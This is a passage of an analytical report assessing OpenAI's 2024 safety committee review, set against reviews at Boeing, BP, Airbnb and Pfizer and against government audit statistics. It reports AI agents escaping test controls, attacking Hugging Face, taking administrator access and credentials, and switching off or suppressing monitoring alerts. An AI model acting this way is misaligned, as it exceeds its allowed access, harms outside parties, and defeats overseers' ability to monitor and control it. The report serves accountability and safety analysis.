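| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
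| A weekend in mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July |

The strange message board is easier to recognize as a warning after the disaster than it was in May, when it might reasonably have seemed like a curiosity among a large number of experiments. The later decisions are harder to excuse. People who could have stopped the tests let them continue on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders had already connected the suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, and again on 7 July, when the company had already seen agents bring down one of its servers.

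OpenAI also lacked the tool most likely to have explained what the agents were doing, because the chain-of-thought monitors did not run during these tests. These monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and can flag a plan to break a rule. OpenAI had previously stressed the importance of monitoring the AI systems it uses internally, so its practice differed from its stated process at a point where the risk was high.

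Much less is known about the SSC. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, the crashed server or the missing monitors. If nobody did, the committee had the usual weakness of part-time directors. Otherwise, it either accepted the risk or asked for changes that did not come in time.

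California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had disclosed to Bonta's office over eighty occasions on which agents escaped its control in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as cases OpenAI reported itself, not as confirmed attacks. A safety committee might miss one unusual event, but it would normally be briefed on eighty.

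The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. Not For Private Gain accepts that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Problems at competitors make the failure less surprising, but they don't explain why OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

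The September 2024 update focused the committee's work on releases. The committee would be briefed on "safety evaluations for major model releases" and could delay a release. One of the two models in the July tests had not been released, so under that update alone, the committee would have had no launch of that model to delay. The 2025 agreements extended its oversight to model development, so by July 2026 the committee was responsible for this kind of risk. It remains unclear whether the committee had the information and staff to act on that risk.

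### A safety framework with a gap at the top

In 2024 OpenAI promised an "integrated safety and security framework with clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the SSC would approve. The closest thing to it is the revised Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, seven months after the update.

The revision sets two danger levels for capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing one at the Critical level. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company would also start publishing reports on how well its safeguards work.

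The SSC has a fairly distant role in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. An internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". The later restructuring agreements let the SSC require safeguards itself, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework to match, so it still gave management the final decision.

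The launch criteria were not clear enough to settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex either. A watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing that model, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The two sides disagreed about what the rule meant, so test results alone might not have settled the matter.

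A larger gap was that the framework set out no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain points out that in September 2026 the framework was seventeen months old and still lacked these safeguards, although OpenAI had by then classed its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

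OpenAI had protected Astra with isolated testing environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model and extra monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it needed them. They may still have been good, but nobody could compare them with a standard that OpenAI had set under less pressure.

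On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI some credit for recognising the problem, but argues that a framework that changes after an incident has not served its purpose.

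Parts of a new system have appeared since. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may or may not be the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

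By 18 November the company had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the SSC. The word "may" leaves open which decisions have to reach either body.

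The August promise had no completion date, so it initially scored 1 on the checklist. To raise the score to 3, a reader would need a dated new version of the framework that lists the safeguards for Critical models and gives the SSC the powers in the restructuring agreements. A score of 4 would also require evidence that staff follow the new version.

People also dispute whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, which works on the framework. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, reported that Kolter described the team in his May testimony as one of several existing safety groups. They put the number of people working on safety at about 200. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that the company kept the post of Head of Preparedness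 and that its chief research officer said the merger would give safety engineers a say earlier in development.

This evidence shows that OpenAI had not abolished the team before May, but it doesn't establish what happened afterwards. A company can keep a job title while moving the staff elsewhere. Staff lists from before and after the merger would show how many people still work on preparedness, which matters more than the team's name.

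### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It announced the two-week training pause on 18 August and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The September escape then led to the 11-day stop.

Some of this work had to stay paused until it met a standard. Glaese said teams could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This condition is a stronger control than a fixed two-week break, because a team can't resume just by waiting. To check that OpenAI kept to it, an outsider would need the standard and the date each project met it.

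OpenAI also held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which its November account gives as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time" to reach its standards. That "we" could mean the managers, the SSC or both. Under the April 2025 framework, management would have made the decision, while under the restructuring agreements the committee could have imposed it.

If the SSC insisted on holding back a model that management wanted to sell, this would be its most important known intervention. If management held the model back without being asked, the case would show that OpenAI can restrain itself, but would add nothing to the committee's record. It is not publicly known which happened, so neither the SSC nor the 2024 review should get credit for the decision yet.

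### Security, openness and outside testing

The July incident also tested the security promises of 2024. OpenAI had said it was expanding "internal information segmentation", or dividing its data and systems so that a person or program that gets into one part can't reach the rest. In 2026 the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored passwords and other credentials. OpenAI may have divided its systems more strictly than before, but the divisions weren't strict enough to stop its own models.

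Since then OpenAI has cut the computers that train frontier models off from the internet and set teams of its strongest models to try to break out. In November it also introduced Control Room, a system to track and stop AI workloads. These are strong measures because they don't depend on staff remembering a rule. But early in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company deserves some credit for finding and disclosing this weakness, but the weakness also means that expanding the monitoring did not make it reliable straight away.

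The promised extra security staff and the proposed centre for sharing threat information are harder to track. The staffing promise stays at 1 unless a reader can find headcounts from before and after the review, and the centre stays at 1 unless a reader can find an announcement that it has opened.

OpenAI has explained more of its safety work, as it said it would. It published a progress report on its voluntary commitments in February 2025 and a technical report on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. But each report had an obvious cause other than the 2024 review. The progress report came ahead of an international summit in Paris and covered promises from earlier summits, as OpenAI (2025) wrote in its introduction. The technical report followed an attack that the victim had already made public.

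The company has been less open about the committee itself. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish the text of the SSC's approval right, the committee's budget and staff, and an account of when it has used its powers. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. The first was due soon after this request, and would be a natural place to include this information.

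Independent testing has grown the most. METR and Redwood investigated the July incident and tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the four embedded assessors followed in November. OpenAI has done more than it promised in 2024, which was only to "explore more opportunities" for such work.

### Which changes the review can take credit for

The table grades the main changes as the evidence stood in December 2026 and gives the most likely source of each.

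| Change | Grade | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and the employees leave the SSC, and Kolter chairs it | 4I | The 2024 review |
| The SSC can delay releases | 3I | The 2024 review, later strengthened by the attorneys general |
| The SSC gains a right to approve safety decisions, and its chair stays off the corporation's board | 3I | The attorneys general |
| Revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | 3I | Partly the 2024 review |
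| Safety cases, wider monitoring and isolated training | 3S | The July incident and Astra's abilities |
| Embedded assessors | 3I | Anthropic's pledge, the July incident and the White House accord |
| Stricter division of information | 3S | Unclear before July 2026, then the incident |
| More security staff | 1I | Unclear |

The new membership gets a 4 because the attorneys general recognised the committee in their agreements and Kolter described its work in court. The power to delay stays at 3 because, although Kolter's evidence shows that the committee has used it, no outsider has confirmed that every major release went to the committee first.

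The review is the most plausible cause of these changes. OpenAI presented them as the committee's recommendations, they were specific, and they took power away from the chief executive, who had helped write them. But OpenAI might have made even these changes without a review, because it was under public scrutiny in 2024 and a board can appoint an independent committee quickly.

The review may also have had an indirect effect. When the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI in 2025, the company already had an independent safety committee with a chair and some experience of reviewing launches. Strengthening that committee's rights was probably easier than designing a new body. The attorneys general could have demanded a new body anyway, so what they achieved was only partly due to the review.

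The most expensive changes came later and under much greater pressure. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused training and rebuilt its research systems. During those months, fifteen states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California moved from an investigation to a subpoena and then a lawsuit. OpenAI was also responding to an attack by its own agents and to a new model that it considered potentially dangerous. We can't separate these causes, but the ninety-day review had ended almost two years earlier and had publicly recommended nothing as specific as these changes.

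OpenAI and Not For Private Gain disagree mainly about what these facts mean. OpenAI presents the pauses and safety cases as evidence that it slows down when its standards require it. In Not For Private Gain's view, OpenAI wrote its safeguards after it needed them, and its committee may not have had the means to intervene. OpenAI's case is stronger for the months after July 2026, when it gave up training time and held back a model. The evidence from the months before favours its critics, because OpenAI ran its riskiest tests without the monitors even though it had an independent committee with the power to halt releases.

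## Four reviews in other industries: Boeing, BP, Airbnb and a Pfizer drug trial

OpenAI's review is recent, and the company still holds most of the records that would show what it changed. The results of some older reviews have had more time to become public. Boeing, BP and Airbnb each promised reforms after a disaster or a scandal, and later evidence shows some of what happened next. In the fourth case, a drug trial that Pfizer ended in December 2006, the committee began work before anyone knew of any harm.

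### Boeing reorganises after two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In April 2019 Boeing's board appointed a committee to review how the company designed and developed aircraft. Boeing (2019) called the review independent, but the committee's chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was a Boeing director. Boeing also said Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chairman and chief executive, had initiated the review.

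The committee could only recommend changes, though it was advising a board that had power over management. It submitted its recommendations on 26 August, and in September the board announced that it had adopted them:

- Create a product safety organisation that reports to senior management and to a committee of the board.
- Have engineers throughout the company report to the chief engineer.
- Set up a formal programme to record design lessons from the past.
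- Send all safety reports to the chief engineer.
- Work with airlines to re-examine the assumptions about pilots behind cockpit design.
- Extend the work of the company's safety promotion centre to all employees.

Most of these change who reports to whom, or who reads what. They could improve many decisions, but none would by itself stop a faulty aircraft from leaving the factory.

Boeing acted quickly on the board's recommendations. Muilenburg announced the first changes five days after the board published them, and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee of three directors became responsible for overseeing safety from design to delivery. Over the next two years, Boeing opened an online channel called Speak Up for reporting concerns and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also introduced a safety management system, which consists of company-wide procedures for finding hazards,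 reducing the risk and checking that the remedy works. In 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted this system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

The FAA lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees do some of its certification work, such as approving designs and witnessing tests. A Boeing manager who controls their salaries could put pressure on them. In 2021 Boeing also separated the organisation that manages these employees from its design engineers and business units.

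### What Boeing's staff told an outside panel

A 2020 law required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys, and held over 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the FAA. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

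The panel found that Boeing's safety procedures reflected international and FAA standards, but that many employees didn't know the procedures or their purpose. The documents were complicated and kept changing. When Boeing revised its main safety manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those reports.

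The board had adopted the reorganisation of the certification staff, but its implementation had stalled. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite what the panel called the "on paper" change. The written procedures the panel reviewed still described the old structure. The panel did find that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere. About four and a half years after the board adopted the recommendation, the reorganisation would get 3I on the checklist.

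Boeing also could not show whether these changes worked. The panel asked for measures of the company's efforts to help certification staff make sound decisions. Boeing supplied none, and panel members concluded that it was not actively monitoring the results. Its safety training figures counted the people who had finished the course but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety determined about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

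The panel used mostly qualitative methods and did not report what share of employees gave each answer. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first, which could have made them more guarded. Boeing also showed the panel a plan for finishing the work, so some of the gap may have been due to honest delay. But delay does not easily explain the missing measurements, because a company can start measuring before a reform is complete.

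On 5 January 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. (A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage that an airline isn't using as an exit.) Shepardson and Catchpole reported that the aircraft was missing four key bolts. This was a production failure, but the 2019 review had examined only design and development. The duties of the board's permanent safety committee had included manufacturing from the start.

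### The FAA gives Boeing ninety days

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, sent more inspectors into the factories, and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. On 28 February, two days after the panel's report came out, the FAA gave Boeing ninety days to produce a plan to fix what the FAA called "systemic" quality problems (Johnsson 2024, *Boeing slapped with 90-day ultimatum for plan to fix ‘systemic’ quality-control issues*).

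Here too the deadline covered only a plan, but the FAA checked progress after thirty and sixty days and continued its checks after Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May. According to FAA (2024), Boeing had to report the results of completed actions and explain how it would monitor the rest. Senior FAA officials would meet the company every week to go through its performance figures, and would review its progress every month.

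The FAA also made Boeing choose performance indicators with set limits. Michael Whitaker, then head of the agency, told Congress that crossing a limit would trigger corrective action (Whitaker (2024), in *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan*). Because the limits are set in advance, people at the company don't have to argue under pressure about when to act. If too many aircraft move down the line with unfinished work, for example, nobody has to persuade a production manager that the number is worrying.

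The FAA had strong ways to enforce this. Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so the production limit cost Boeing money for as long as it lasted. Boeing also could not approve its own 737 MAX aircraft for delivery, because the FAA had taken over issuing the final safety certificate for each new one after the crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Boeing says it now applies the same criteria everywhere on its production line to decide whether an aircraft should wait while a team finishes or checks a job. Teams used to decide this for themselves, according to Hector Silva, its vice president of quality. Head Topics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027* reports that the change has helped to halve "travelled work", jobs that staff complete after the aircraft has left the station where they should have been done. This measure is relevant because such out-of-sequence work partly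 explains the door-plug accident, but the figure comes from Boeing.

The FAA ran a better test before it returned full authority to issue the certificates. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks for some aircraft. FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in both kinds of week over eight months, and the agency let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July 2026. Boeing could have failed this test if its inspectors had passed aircraft that the FAA's would have stopped. But staff knew whose week it was, and the announcement gives no defect counts, so readers have to trust the FAA's comparison.

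The FAA raised Boeing's 737 production limit to 42 a month in October 2025 and cleared the company to build 47 in May 2026. Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) quoted Kelly Ortberg, the chief executive, saying that all its performance indicators had been "very positive", which gives outsiders no number to check. In November Boeing was still building about 42 a month and expected to reach 47 early in 2027. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay to a shortage of wings. Boeing has also opened a fourth 737 production line, which must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

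Other things may also have improved quality. Output in 2024 fell well below the FAA's limit because of investigations and a strike, according to Fortune (2025), and a slower line gives workers more time. Ortberg took over in August 2024 and might have demanded changes without the FAA. But one of his remarks suggests that the new rules do limit production. In AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*, he says that Boeing's main 737 factory cannot reach the 57 aircraft a month the company once hoped for "with our current safety and quality processes".

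The FAA agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and is tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A public list of each recommendation's status would show whether the certification engineers now report to their new supervisors.

### BP's refineries and the Baker panel

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. In August the U.S. Chemical Safety Board issued an urgent recommendation for an independent review, and BP formed and paid for an eleven-member panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2007), the panel's task was to assess how well BP's North American management oversaw safety.

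The panel could investigate and publish, but it could not order BP to do anything. It reported in January 2007, fifteen months after BP appointed it, and found "material deficiencies" in safety at BP's five US refineries.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) begins by stating that "Process safety accidents can be prevented." Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous substances, while personal safety covers injuries such as falls. The panel concluded that BP had taken its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates did not measure the risk of an explosion, because a refinery can have very few falls in the years before it explodes.

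The panel made ten recommendations. In the first three, reproduced in *BP Baker Panel Report* (Brazier, 2007), it asked for effective leadership on process safety, a comprehensive system for managing process safety risks, and better knowledge of process safety at every level from executives to refinery workers. These aims are sensible, but it would be hard to say when BP had achieved "effective leadership". The panel also wanted BP's board to monitor the work closely.

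According to Reliable Plant, BP announced on the day of the report that it would implement the report's recommendations. Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said the agency expected to vote on closing its urgent recommendation once it had studied the report. The agency had asked for a review and BP had provided one, so the agency could close the recommendation before BP had repaired anything in a refinery.

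BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, as an independent expert to report on its progress each year to the board's safety, ethics and environment assurance committee. Wilson knew what the panel had meant by each recommendation, and his job continued long after public attention had moved on, but he had no power to penalise BP.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, did have that power. In October 2009 it proposed penalties of about $87 million against BP over the Texas City refinery. Most of this was for hazards that, according to the regulator, BP had agreed to fix after the explosion but had not fixed. BP disputed this, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the unfinished fixes.

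Those fixes came from BP's 2005 settlement with the regulator, not from the Baker panel's ten recommendations, so BP could have been making progress on the recommendations while falling behind on the settlement. To judge a company's response to an accident, a reader needs every list of promises it made, including those in legal settlements.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The Baker panel had reviewed BP's US refineries, not its drilling, so the disaster doesn't prove that the review failed, as people sometimes claim. BP could have carried out every recommendation at its refineries without changing anything on a rig. The disaster reflects more on BP's senior management and its board committee, who were responsible for the whole company and had three years to ask whether the same weaknesses existed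 elsewhere.

It is difficult to say how much the panel improved the refineries. Major explosions are too rare for a few years without one to prove much. BP was also under pressure from two federal agencies, and it would have had reasons to spend money on Texas City without the panel's advice.

### Airbnb reviews discrimination by its hosts

In spring 2016, several Airbnb guests said publicly that hosts had turned them away because of their race. In early June, the company announced a ninety-day review (Fortune, 2016). It hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington legislative office, to lead the review. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, helped with a new anti-discrimination policy.

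Airbnb's own executives did much of the reviewing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Airbnb's Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion* quotes the company describing a team with members from every department. Murphy told Essence that before accepting, she had looked into Airbnb to make sure the exercise would not be superficial. She could advise the company and put her reputation behind the result, but she could not make the company change its website.

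The company met its deadline. Murphy (2016), in *Airbnb’s Work to Fight Discrimination and Build Inclusion*, published the results on 8 September. Airbnb committed itself to several changes, which vary a lot in strength:

| Change | How it works | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Community commitment | Users promise to treat others without bias | W |
| Training on unconscious bias | Hosts learn about their own prejudices | W |
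| Open Doors | Airbnb finds another place for a guest who has met discrimination | I |
| Permanent product team | Engineers and researchers look for ways to reduce bias | I |
| More Instant Book listings | Guests book without the host's approval | S |
| Less emphasis on photos | Hosts see less of a guest's appearance when deciding | W to S, depending on the design |

Instant Book is strong because it removes a decision where a host could discriminate, but it only helps where hosts use it. Open Doors helps guests after they have been harmed and depends on them reporting it.

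The commitment on photos shows how much a measure's strength can depend on a detail. Hosts could still look at a smaller photo before answering a guest's request. In October 2018, two years after the review, Airbnb changed its system so that hosts normally see the photo only after they accept a booking, which means they don't have to remember to ignore it. Hosts still see the guest's name, which can suggest race. They could also cancel after seeing the photo, although a cancellation leaves a record that Airbnb can examine.

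Murphy wrote in a three-year review, published by Airbnb (2020), that she had continued to work closely with the company on its commitments. When Airbnb announced the review, it quoted her as saying that the company "did not allow my recommendations to gather dust on a shelf". Her judgement is well informed, and the photo change supports it, but she was assessing how a company she advised had responded to her own report. She was also judging what Airbnb implemented, which doesn't show whether guests of different races had more equal chances of getting a room.

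Airbnb later set up Project Lighthouse to measure that. The project uses perceived race, meaning the race other people would guess from a guest's name and photo, because hosts who discriminate act on the same kind of guess. Airbnb published the first data in its six-year update. In 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in about 91% of their attempts to book and guests perceived as white in about 94%, so guests perceived as Black failed about one and a half times as often.

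This is an outcome measure, which neither Boeing's 2019 reforms nor OpenAI's 2024 review produced. It shows that a gap remained five years after the review, and Airbnb deserves credit for publishing an unflattering figure. But there is no matching figure from before September 2016, so nobody can calculate whether the review narrowed the gap, or by how much.

Even with a baseline, the cause would be uncertain. Many other things changed over those five years, including where people travelled and what kinds of hosts listed rooms. The two groups might also differ in how late they book or which cities they visit, and either could affect their success without any discrimination. To isolate the effect of the photos, Airbnb could hide them from a random half of its hosts and compare the two halves, much as drug companies test medicines.

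### Pfizer stops a drug trial in a day

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raised levels of "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks. It tested the drug in a trial called ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 7,533 patients took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Pfizer planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years.

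Pfizer's committee was customary for a large trial, not a response to a scandal. The company had hired a board of independent scientists to watch for harm, and every month they compared the results of patients taking torcetrapib with those of the other patients (Global Action on Aging). At their review on 1 December 2006, they saw 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

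The board recommended ending the trial. According to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), the news went from the board to the trial's steering committee and then to Pfizer. Pfizer announced on 2 December that it had heard the recommendation that day, had ended ILLUMINATE and was stopping every other torcetrapib trial. Its researchers were to tell patients to stop taking the drug. The company notified the Food and Drug Administration at 4 p.m. that day, a Saturday.

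According to Patient Care Online, Pfizer gave up a potential billion-dollar drug, and one of its executives had told investors earlier that week that the company was preparing to apply for approval.

*Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that torcetrapib increased the share of patients who died by 0.4 percentage points, and the share who had a serious cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, by 1.2 points. Half the patients had been in the trial for less than 550 days. If the gap in deaths had kept growing at the same rate until the trial's planned end, roughly sixty more patients would have died.

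### How the monitoring board could act so quickly

The trial's board had the numbers it needed because it saw the deaths in each group, while the double-blind design hid the difference between the groups from the people treating the patients. Boeing's directors, by contrast, had to work out what to look at and then ask the company for it.

It also had a comparison group. Patients with heart disease often die for reasons unrelated to a trial, so 82 deaths alone would have been hard to interpret. Because the trial assigned patients at random, the other group showed roughly how many deaths to expect without the drug.

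Trial boards can also agree on a stopping limit before they see any results. The limit is how unlikely a difference must be, if the drug is harmless, before the board recommends stopping. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would happen slightly less than once in a hundred trials. The December figures would therefore have been enough to stop the trial under a limit of one in a hundred, but not under a limit of one in a thousand.

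Setting the limit takes judgement. A board that looks at the data every month has many chances to see bad results that are due to chance, so a limit that is easy to reach would end many trials of useful drugs, while one that is harder to reach lets more patients come to harm before the board acts. But the members can debate this calmly at the start, when nobody knows which drug or company the limit will hurt.

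The board could only recommend closing the trial, but Pfizer followed its advice even though doing so was costly. Axon ignored similarly costly advice in 2022. If Pfizer had continued the trial, it would have had to explain to doctors, regulators and patients why it was still giving people the drug after its own monitors had counted 31 extra deaths. The doctors would probably have refused to go on. Because the evidence was clear and Pfizer needed other people's cooperation, the recommendation was almost as strong as a veto.

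The committee's influence is also easiest to see in this case. Pfizer was preparing to sell the drug when the board reported its findings, and abandoned it the next day. It is hard to think of anything else that weekend that could explain the change. The company might have discovered the deaths itself later, but the trial had been due to run until 2009.

The board acted quickly once the evidence was clear, but it first had to wait for enough rare events to accumulate. Patients had been joining the trial since August 2004, so the harm had built up over more than two years before the gap was wide enough to act on.

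A company that can run a randomised comparison could copy much of this. The chatbot company could give a new version to a random half of its users and show its committee the rate of dangerous answers in each half every week. The committee would write down in advance how large a difference would require the company to withdraw the version. This would work for bad medical advice, which is fairly common and easy to count, but not for very rare disasters.

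### Comparing the four cases

Boeing appears twice in the table because its own review in 2019 and the FAA's demand in 2024 worked so differently.

| Review | Outside deadline | Access to data | Power to stop the activity | Published measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's board, 2019 | None | What the company and its advisers supplied | The board could overrule management | Training completed, but little on whether the reforms worked |
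| Boeing's plan for the FAA, 2024 | Ninety days for a plan, with two earlier checks | Inspectors in the factories and regular performance figures | The FAA could limit production and withhold certificates | The FAA's decisions, with few of the figures behind them |
| BP's Baker panel | An outside agency asked for the review | Wide access to five US refineries | None | The panel's report, then yearly progress reports |
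| Airbnb, 2016 | None; the company set its own ninety days | Company records, through a joint effort with executives | None | Booking success by perceived race, first published six years later |
| ILLUMINATE's monitoring board | None; it met every month | Deaths and illnesses in each group | Formally advice, which Pfizer followed within a day | Deaths and cardiovascular events |

Deadlines seem to matter less than one might expect. Airbnb met its deadline, but its most important change to photos came two years later. ILLUMINATE's board had no final deadline and acted fastest. The FAA's deadline probably helped because the agency kept inspecting after the deadline had passed.

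Access to data looks more important than formal power. The monitoring board and the FAA both saw regular figures that managers had not selected for a presentation, and both knew what result would make them act. Boeing's board had more formal power over the company than the monitoring board had over Pfizer, but its reforms did not include measures that could have shown they were stalling.

The table leaves out the scope of each review, which was a problem in two of the cases. Boeing reviewed design and later had a failure in production, and BP reviewed refineries and later had a disaster on a rig. OpenAI's 2024 update had a similar gap because it concentrated on releases, while the Hugging Face attack began in internal testing. Companies tend to review the part of the business that has just failed. As soon as a company announces a review, it is worth asking which other parts have the same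 weakness and who is checking them.

Four hand-picked cases cannot prove which feature matters. These are famous and well documented, and a review that worked without attracting attention or failed without an accident would be much less likely to appear here. The organisations also differ in almost every other way. A drug trial tests one pill to answer one question, while Boeing has 182,000 employees and thousands of suppliers, so ILLUMINATE might have looked more successful whatever rules its board followed.

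The two Boeing reviews are a fairer comparison because the company is the same. But within a few months the FAA added a deadline, inspectors, performance limits and a cap on production, and Boeing changed its chief executive the same summer. If the factories are now safer, any of these, or a combination of them, could be the reason.

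## How often recommendations and mandated procedures change practice

Counts across many organisations are a better guide to how often recommendations lead to change than a few famous cases. The longest-running counts come from US government bodies that make recommendations but usually can't enforce them.

### Government recommendations after four or five years

By fiscal year 2025, federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations that GAO, Congress's auditor, had made five years earlier, short of its 80% target, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for that year. GAO makes many recommendations (1,833 in fiscal year 2025 alone), so the rate doesn't depend on a handful of cases.

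Through 2024, GAO measured the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented after four years. That rate was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. It rose to 77% in 2025, but agencies had been given a fifth year, so the rise doesn't show that they suddenly improved. In GAO's past data, the fifth year adds about four percentage points on average, so the 2025 rate would probably have been about 73% after four years. GAO says agencies now take longer because the problems have become more complex and often involve several agencies. Its next annual report, published in November 2026, may have a newer rate.

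Some recommendations are carried out long after the counting period has ended. In October 2014 GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in a required list of all federal programmes. The office did so in January 2025, so the recommendation would have counted as a failure after five years.

An average can also hide inaction on the most important recommendations. NASA's five-year rate was 72%, not far below the government-wide rate. But ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that NASA had made no progress in a year on the three recommendations that GAO had told NASA's leaders to prioritise, which concerned Moon programme costs, cybersecurity risks and contracting. A year is short by GAO's standards, but a company could similarly complete most of its recommendations and leave the most important ones untouched.

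Another GAO count covers proposals since 2011 for reducing duplication and saving money. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and agencies had fully dealt with 1,538 of 2,148 proposals, or 72%, and partly dealt with another 124. Some proposals were recent, so the 72% isn't a completion rate after a fixed period. But it suggests that a sizeable minority of recommendations remain unfinished even when acting on them would save money.

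GAO has a stake in these numbers because it uses the implementation rate to measure its own performance, and an auditor can raise such a rate by recommending easier changes. But GAO checks the evidence before it credits an agency with a change.

### What the NTSB's acceptance figures leave out

In 2025 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 88%. The agency's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* lists slightly lower rates, between 80.5% and 82.5%, for every year from 1988 to 2008.

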